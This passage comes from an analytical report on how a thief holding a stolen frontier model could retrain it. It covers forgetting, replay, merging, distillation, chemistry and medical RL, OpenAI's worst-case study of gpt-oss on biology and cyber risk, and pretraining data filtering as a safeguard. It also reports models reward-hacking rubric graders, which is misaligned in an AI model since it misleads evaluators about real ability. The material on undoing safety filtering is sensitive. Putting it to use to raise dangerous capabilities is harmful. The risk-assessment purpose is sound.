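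Narrower experiments have found more severe damage:

- **Staying on topic.** *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a version of Qwen3-8B trained to answer questions about nutrition. The original acknowledged 99.6% of queries that were not about food, and the trained model only 10.7%.
- **Finding facts in long texts.** *Attention Amnesia in Hybrid LLMs* (2026) covers models that combine attention with cheaper ways of processing text. Fine-tuning on long reasoning solutions made these models worse at finding a fact in a long document, while ordinary instruction tuning did not. The suggested reason is that each step in a reasoning solution depends mostly on the text just before it.
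- **Knowing when it might be wrong.** A well-calibrated model is right about 80% of the time when it gives an answer an 80% probability. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, found that RL with verifiers makes models too confident in wrong answers. Their alternative trains accuracy and confidence separately, and it reduced the problem without losing accuracy.

Some of the damage to a stolen model's calibration was probably done by the developer's own post-training. According to *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026), pretrained models are generally well calibrated, and post-training makes them less so.

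### A lost skill that came back

Some abilities that disappear after further training are still in the weights. Goedel-Prover-V2 is a version of Qwen3-32B further trained on 1.8 million examples of formal mathematics written in Lean, a proof-checking language. On a public test, the original model made correct tool calls 89.4% of the time, but after the mathematics training the rate was close to zero.

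*Awakening the Sleeping Agent* (Chung, Lin and colleagues, 2026) restored the model's tool-calling accuracy to 83.8% with only 100 examples. Every example involved searching a library of theorems, but the model also regained the ability to call the unrelated tools in the test. A hundred examples could hardly have taught that from nothing, so the earlier training must have suppressed the skill without erasing it.

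Chung and colleagues needed both the specialist and the untouched original, Qwen3-32B, to make the examples. The specialist could write proofs but no longer used tools, while Qwen3-32B used tools but wrote proofs that almost never passed the checker. They therefore had Qwen3-32B search for theorems and the specialist write the proof from the results, and kept only proofs that passed and used at least one of the theorems found. A thief could combine a stolen model with a specialist trained from it in the same way.

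### Replaying old data

Replay means mixing examples of old skills into the new training data. Drayson (2026), in *Jupiter-N Technical Report*, used it to adapt Nemotron 3 Super, Nvidia's finished 120-billion-parameter MoE model. Drayson wanted to add Welsh and knowledge of British culture, and to improve the model's use of a computer terminal. The LoRA training took just over nine hours on eight H200 chips, which would cost about $150 at $2 per chip-hour.

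Drayson's final mixture contained three kinds of replay: Nemotron's answers to general chat prompts, long reasoning solutions written by Nemotron, and 15,000 examples from Nvidia's published post-training data. The finished model solved 52.7% of the terminal tasks, up from 43.6%, though the difference is only five tasks out of 55. Its Welsh scores also rose, and it could still follow instructions and solve school mathematics problems.

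Trials on a 4-billion-parameter Nemotron model give some idea of what the owner's data contributed:

| Version of the 4B model | Following instructions | School mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 88.7 | 85.8 |
| New data without replay | 86.1 | 81.7 |
| New data with replay written by the original model | 88.2 | 81.1 |

Training on replies from the original model almost restored instruction following but did not improve mathematics. The replay prompts were about chat and instructions, so the mathematics loss may be due more to the choice of prompts than to the lack of Nvidia's data. Drayson also changed other settings between runs and didn't test the large model without Nvidia's examples. The trials therefore do not show that an outsider needs the owner's data.

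### Smaller updates and merged weights

A trainer can also limit how far the weights move, for example by using LoRA at a low rank. Merging limits the change afterwards by combining the trained weights with the original ones. In the simplest form, each merged weight is

(1 − a) × original + a × trained

When a is 0.5, a weight that training moved from 0.20 to 0.30 ends up at 0.25. This halves the change whether it helped or harmed the model.

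Thede and colleagues tested both methods and found that, with both, settings that preserved more of the old abilities also lost more of the improvement in law. Chung and colleagues tried merging Goedel-Prover-V2 with Qwen3-32B in ten-percent steps. As tool use recovered, success at proving theorems fell, and none of the merged models was good at both.

*ReasonCACHE* (2026) notes that LoRA is fully reversible, an advantage these comparisons leave out. A thief could switch the added matrices on for work in the specialised field and off for everything else. A thief who trained every weight could also keep the original stolen file and go back to it. Forgetting therefore does the most harm when a single task needs both the old skills and the new ones, as when an agent has to apply specialist knowledge while using tools and following long instructions.

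Distillation can also add knowledge with less risk that the model drifts away from the original. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026), a model serves as its own teacher. The teacher copy has an article and a worked answer in its prompt, while the student answers without them and learns from the teacher's token probabilities. Students trained this way scored 89% on questions about the new material, compared with 75% when the teacher's prompt included only the article. Cursor similarly inserted hints to correct individual mistakes in Composer 2.5.

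### Training one field after another

Improving a model broadly means training it in many fields, and training in one can undo progress in another. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes in detail how Nvidia dealt with this. Nvidia built the model from the same 30-billion-parameter base model it had used for the earlier Nemotron 3 Nano, so the two finished models differ only in their post-training.

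After supervised fine-tuning on millions of examples, the team trained the model with RL in stages, choosing the order based on which stages harmed which skills. Training on precise instructions made replies less appealing to people, while later training on human preferences barely affected instruction following. The team therefore trained on instructions first, for about 180 steps. It then trained on science questions, tool calls and structured output together for 70 steps, since these did not interfere with one another.

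By then some skills had slipped. RL on checkable tasks can shorten a model's reasoning, for example, which hurts its mathematics. To recover them, the team used multi-teacher on-policy distillation, in which each prompt goes to the teacher that is best in its field. All the teachers were earlier versions of the same model:

- For mathematics, the teacher was the checkpoint from before any RL.
- For chat, it was a copy of that checkpoint trained separately on human preferences.
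- For instructions, science and tools, it was a checkpoint from the RL stages just completed.

This took only 40 to 50 steps. In a separate comparison on difficult chat prompts, 52 steps of distillation raised the score from 71.5% to 85.5%, while 160 steps of RL on human preferences reached 80.7%. But the team had to train the chat teacher with RL first, so distillation saves steps only in combining skills that models have already learned. Four more RL stages followed, covering human preferences, long documents, programming contests and software repair.

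| Test | Nemotron 3 Nano | Nemotron-Cascade 2 |
|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench v6 (programming) | 68.3 | 87.2 |
| AIME 2025 | 89.1 | 92.4 |
| IFBench (precise instructions) | 71.5 | 82.9 |
| ArenaHard v2 (chat) | 67.7 | 83.5 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 38.8 | 50.2 |
| MMLU-ProX (knowledge in many languages) | 59.5 | 72.5 |
| BFCL v4 (tool calls) | 53.8 | 52.9 |
| WMT24++ (translation) | 86.2 | 84.1 |

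The newer model is better on nearly every test that Yang and colleagues report for both, but slightly worse on tool calls and translation. The comparison shows that one model can improve in many fields at once if the trainer watches for interference and keeps old checkpoints to use as teachers. It does not show what would happen if someone continued training the finished Nano, because both started from the base model.

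Nvidia has also found limits to this method. In the much larger Nemotron 3 Ultra, according to Interconnects, the student recovered much of what its teachers could do, but usually not all of it. Teachers trained through very different processes also combined poorly, because the student generated text unlike what they would have generated, which made their grading less reliable. A thief's specialists would all be trained from the stolen model, which should help, unless long training on outside data had made them very different from one another.

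### Working without the owner's data and tests

Not having the owner's training data seems to be the smaller loss for a thief. Thinking Machines had none of Alibaba's training data, yet it recovered all but two points of its assistant's instruction-following score. Its researchers suspect that training on replies from the original model protects instruction following better than training on the original pretraining data would. A thief can generate as many of these replies as needed with the stolen model, and the public prompts in Tülu 3 are enough to start with.

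The computing required also looks manageable. With LoRA, one copy of the frozen weights can serve as both teacher and student. A thief who trained every weight would need a second copy for the teacher, but it would take up far less memory than the copy being trained.

A lack of tests is a bigger problem. The thief can use the original model to repair only the skills that their prompts use, and a thief who prompts it with English chat may never discover that the further-trained model has got worse at Welsh or at handling long documents. The developer has user complaints and internal tests built up over years. Public benchmarks can replace some of these, and Thede and colleagues have released their evaluation code and data.

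The thief can also run the original and the trained copy on the same varied prompts and look for large differences in their token probabilities. This needs no answer key and would help find where the model had changed, but people or reliable verifiers would still have to judge whether each change was an improvement. A thief training for one narrow purpose could skip most of that work, while someone trying to build a better general model than the developer's would have to repeat it after each major stage of training.

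## Training for chemistry, biology and security

Someone who trains a stolen model for a single profession can accept it getting somewhat worse at other tasks, but still needs a way to score the model's answers. Software can mark most mathematics and code, but checking an answer in chemistry may require a laboratory experiment, and in medicine it may depend on what happens to a patient. Neither check is practical in a training run that scores many thousands of answers. Trainers therefore use substitutes, such as programs that predict a molecule's properties or language models that mark answers against a checklist. Small models trained this way have beaten frontier models on particular tests, but a high score is weaker evidence of ability when the marking is unreliable.

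### How FutureHouse trained ether0

*Training a Scientific Reasoning Model for Chemistry* (Narayanan, Bou and colleagues, 2025) describes ether0, a model from the American research organisation FutureHouse. The researchers started from Mistral-Small-24B-Instruct, an open-weight assistant with 24 billion parameters, and did no continued pretraining on chemistry. The model writes molecules in SMILES, a notation that represents atoms and bonds with ordinary characters, such as CCO for ethanol.

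The training set contained 640,730 problems, which fall roughly into six families:

| Family | Problems | Source of the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Working out a structure from a name, a description or partial evidence | 203,000 | Software compares the answer with the known structure |
| Proposing a molecule with a given formula, fragment or chemical group | 168,000 | Software checks each requirement |
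| Changing a molecule's solubility | 116,000 | A trained model predicts solubility, and software checks the other requirements |
| Proposing a reaction that makes a given molecule | 67,000 | A trained model predicts the product |
| Predicting the product of a reaction | 61,000 | Software compares the answer with the recorded product |
| Judging measured properties, such as scent | 16,000 | Multiple choice |

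Software could mark nearly all of this, so FutureHouse avoided the expert-written tasks that cost laboratories hundreds of dollars each. For the last family, no program can reliably assess such properties in a new molecule, so the model had to choose between molecules that chemists had already measured. There were far fewer of these problems.

Some of the automatic marking was also unreliable. Molecular Transformer, the program that predicted reaction products, got only 64.1% of FutureHouse's own test reactions right, so training probably rewarded some bad proposals and failed to reward some good ones. On other tasks, the model's answers met the stated requirements but contained fragments that chemists would not want. Narayanan and colleagues dropped those answers from later training examples and added a bonus for better molecules near the end of training.

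Training had four stages:

- The team fine-tuned the model on 14,021 pieces of reasoning by DeepSeek R1, which the Mistral model had shortened. R1 solved fewer than 1% of the problems in many tasks, so the team kept its wrong answers too.
- It trained seven specialists with GRPO, each on one task or a group of related ones.
- It fine-tuned a single model on the original examples and 186,010 answers collected from the specialists' training.
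- It trained that model with GRPO on all the tasks together.

During GRPO, up to 90% of the groups of attempts had identical scores and taught the model nothing. At that peak, a trainer who discarded those groups and tried again would need ten times as many attempts. The FutureHouse software instead kept a pool of problems that had recently produced both successes and failures, and drew part of each batch from it.

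The last stage used 384 H100 chips for four days, or about 37,000 GPU-hours. At $2 per GPU-hour, that is about $74,000. This total excludes the seven specialists, which used 24 to 72 chips each.

### What ether0 gained and lost

ether0 scored higher on every family of open-ended problems than the general-purpose models in the comparison, which included Claude and OpenAI's o1. It also beat two chemistry models and the average of four human contractors, who could use drawing software but not the internet. It scored 50.1% on the multiple-choice questions, slightly below o1's 52.2%. Narayanan and colleagues suggest that ether0 did relatively better on open-ended problems because it had far more of them to practise on, and because many have several right answers, so it could explore without memorising one.

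The ether0 model needed less chemical data than Molecular Transformer, a conventional program. Molecular Transformer reached 64.1% after training on nearly 480,000 reactions, while ether0 reached 70% after training on 46,000. When the team retrained Molecular Transformer on ether0's smaller set, it stayed below 30%. But ether0 was built from a model whose general pretraining probably included a good deal of chemistry.

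RL did not fill every gap in that knowledge. In one example, ether0 worked out the structure of the plant compound azaleatin but apparently had not learned its name, so it made up "quercetin-C", after a related compound.

The training also destroyed the Mistral model's general ability to follow instructions and hold a conversation. FutureHouse did not train ether0 to use tools, although chemists who design small molecules rely heavily on them. FutureHouse also doesn't expect the model to do well in inorganic chemistry.

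The comparison models date from 2025 or earlier, and ether0 began as an assistant that did not reason at length, so a stolen frontier model would probably gain less from training on the same problems.

### Medical answers marked against a checklist

Many professional questions have no single right answer that software can check. *HuatuoGPT-3* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) trained medical models partly on multiple-choice questions and partly on open-ended ones with a rubric, a checklist of points a good answer should cover. GPT-5 Chat wrote the open-ended questions and rubrics from published case reports. A small grading model trained on GPT-4.1's judgements marked the attempts.

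The main test, HealthBench, uses rubrics written by doctors. Its score is the points earned, minus any penalties, divided by the total of the positive points. Suppose a rubric offers 5, 3 and 2 points for useful advice and takes away 4 for a dangerous suggestion. An answer that earns the 5 and the 3 but makes the dangerous suggestion scores

(5 + 3 − 4) / 10 = 0.4

The largest HuatuoGPT-3 model started from Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B. The first two tests below use rubrics, and the other three have fixed answers.

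| Test | Qwen3.8-27B | HuatuoGPT-3-27B | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench Professional | 33.3 | 71.4 | 62.5 | 46.4 |
| HealthBench | 55.5 | 70.1 | 57.8 | 53.5 |
| Medbullets | 80.5 | 87.3 | 88.9 | 89.9 |
| MMLU-Pro, medical part | 84.8 | 87.5 | 87.6 | 88.6 |
| MedXpertQA | 40.8 | 48.1 | 64.4 | 72.0 |

HuatuoGPT-3 beats both frontier models on tests graded against a rubric, but neither on tests with fixed answers. On MedXpertQA, the hardest of the three knowledge tests, it trails GPT-6 Astra by 16 points. The training seems to have improved its ability to write thorough clinical answers more than its medical knowledge.

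There are several reasons to discount the rubric scores. GPT-4.1 marks the ordinary HealthBench test, and the training grader had learned from GPT-4.1, so the model may have adapted to what GPT-4.1 scores highly. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds that a smaller model trained on medical rubrics shows the same reward-hacking patterns on HealthBench as in the paper's main tests, though weaker. About three-quarters of HealthBench's criteria reward an answer for including something, which favours answers that cover many points.

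HuatuoGPT-3's lead on HealthBench Professional is harder to dismiss, because that test uses a different grader and corrects for length. But an 8-billion-parameter model from the same study ties with the 9-billion-parameter HuatuoGPT-3 on ordinary HealthBench, at 67.2, and scores only 37.1 on the Professional version, where HuatuoGPT-3 scores 68.3. This difference between the tests suggests that the length of answers strongly affects scores. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that grading by a model cannot fully prevent reward hacking and does not replace assessment by experts.

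### Teaching facts that the model never produces

RL alone has a particular weakness in fields that depend on facts. Chen and colleagues made up a drug called "AHA-Medicine" and rewarded a model for naming it. Pure RL failed because the model never produced the name, so there was nothing to reward. Adding a teacher's answer to each group of attempts didn't help either, because training barely raised the probability of tokens that were very unlikely to begin with.

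In that mixed method, the push on a token of probability p is proportional to p(1 − p). In supervised fine-tuning it is proportional to 1 − p. For a token with a probability of 0.001, the pushes are

0.001 × 0.999 ≈ 0.001 and 0.999

which makes RL's push a thousand times weaker. Chen and colleagues rescaled it to match fine-tuning whenever a teacher's token had a probability below 0.1 and the answer had scored above average. Their model then learned the invented fact quickly.

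They also stopped using a teacher's answer once one of the model's own attempts scored at least as well. Without this rule, an 8-billion-parameter model's HealthBench score fell from 65.4 to 52.7, close to the teacher's own 51.9. With the rule, a much weaker teacher was nearly as useful as a strong one, with final scores of 66.0 and 67.2 respectively.

A thief without a stronger model could therefore still use outside answers to introduce facts, if the answers are right. But these experiments started from a base model that scored only 22.1. A frontier model would soon match most of a weaker teacher's answers, and training would go back to ordinary RL. Chen and colleagues have not tested the method on models with more than 100 billion parameters.

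The performance of legal models also depends heavily on the model they start from. In *Towards Better Legal Reasoning LLMs* (2026), two older legal specialists averaged 0.37 and 0.45 on a test of legal reasoning, far below most modern general models. A newly trained small model scored 0.689 on one measure of legal knowledge, ahead of 0.644 for Gemini 3 Pro Preview, the best general model on that measure. But good graders are hard to train in law. *LegalRewardBench* (2026), which mainly covers Chinese law, finds that strong general models are currently the most reliable graders of legal answers. Someone with a stolen frontier model would already have a good grader, although it might make the same mistakes as the model it was grading.

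### OpenAI's worst-case study

Before releasing its open-weight gpt-oss models in 2025, OpenAI studied how dangerous an adversary could make them in biology and cybersecurity. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed an adversary with strong technical skills and a computing budget in the millions of dollars who could not build such a model from scratch. They gave the larger gpt-oss model more RL in each field, using OpenAI's methods for training its own reasoning models.

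OpenAI compared the further-trained gpt-oss with its own o3, then a leading closed model, and with the open-weight models DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. Overall, the further-trained gpt-oss remained below o3, which OpenAI had rated below its "High" danger threshold in both biology and cybersecurity. It improved in biology, where it may have moved slightly ahead of the other open models, but barely improved in cybersecurity. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the gpt-oss models.

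Part of the biology gain came from the model refusing fewer requests, not from new ability. Wallace and colleagues were not surprised by the small gain in cybersecurity, because gpt-oss had already been through extensive RL for general work as an agent. But a small gain can also result from the training tasks, as it did with Cognition's SWE-2, and they say their training may not have achieved as much as possible. They did not train the rival open models further, so the comparison gives little evidence of what those models could do with more training.

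The models have changed a great deal since then. In 2025 OpenAI considered every model it had evaluated to be well below its High threshold for cybersecurity. By July 2026 Kimi K3 scored close to leading Western models on popular benchmarks but was far behind them in cybersecurity, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure*. A joint British and American government evaluation, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), included a 32-step simulated exercise. K3 reached step 17 on average and American frontier models reached 28.5, according to Forkast.

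OpenAI's reassuring result is therefore specific to gpt-oss in 2025. It held because gpt-oss started out weaker than o3 and further training did not close the gap. A thief who stole a frontier model would have frontier capabilities before doing any further training. Wallace and colleagues also warned that even small open models might eventually reach the High threshold if progress continued.

### Whether removing knowledge limits later training

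A developer can also try to limit what later training adds by removing hazardous material from the pretraining data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on filtered text and some on unfiltered. The models trained on filtered text scored much lower on hazardous biology and as well as the others on general tests. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training.

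The filtered models also resisted attempts to put the knowledge back. They withstood 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much as models protected only after pretraining. O'Brien and colleagues note that this is still little training, and that someone who could do it could afford to continue. They expect the shortage of good training material in such a field to be a bigger obstacle than computing power. Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using information in the prompt, so they recommend combining it with other protections.

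Filtering training data works only if it removes enough of the material on a subject. OpenAI had roughly halved several sets of biology data for gpt-oss, and Wallace and colleagues found no substantial effect on the model's scores. A model trained on half of a large body of text can probably still learn most of what it would have learned from all of it. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) conclude from several studies that filtering works best when it removes a whole scientific field, and less well for narrow topics or for tendencies such as writing abusive text. They also say that enough further training on enough data can undo any safeguard, so the aim is to make doing so expensive.

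Newer research suggests that developers could increase the further training needed to restore filtered knowledge. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, used ordinary medical text as a harmless stand-in for dangerous text. They filtered it out and also trained the model during pretraining to predict such text badly. To catch up with an unfiltered model, a one-billion-parameter model then needed more than 20 times as many tokens of further training as it did after filtering alone. Nobody knows yet whether the ratio would hold at frontier scale.

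The timing matters because an ability is extremely hard to remove once a base model has it, as *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) notes. The paper also says that most frontier laboratories do some basic filtering. A stolen model might therefore lack some knowledge, but neither a thief nor anyone estimating the danger could assume that it did.

In a recent example at a much larger scale, Moonshot removed cyberattack material from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training. Constantin reports that on the company's own test of hacking ability, a version trained with the material scored 90.5% and the released model scored 81%. The earlier K3 had scored 33.3%, so the removal took away only about a sixth of the improvement. DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, an open-weight model that was already available to anyone, scored 85.7% on the same test, higher than the released K3.1 Pro.

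This is a weaker test of filtering than *Deep Ignorance*. According to Maier, K3.1 Pro has the same base as K3 and differs mainly in its post-training, so it probably kept most of what K3 had learned in pretraining. The two scores also compare the models as Moonshot trained them, without any attempt by someone else to restore the lost ability. Hacking may be especially hard to filter out because it overlaps so much with ordinary programming and defensive security, which Casper and colleagues list as an open problem. The security gains of Cognition's SWE-2.1 also suggest this, since they came partly from general training.
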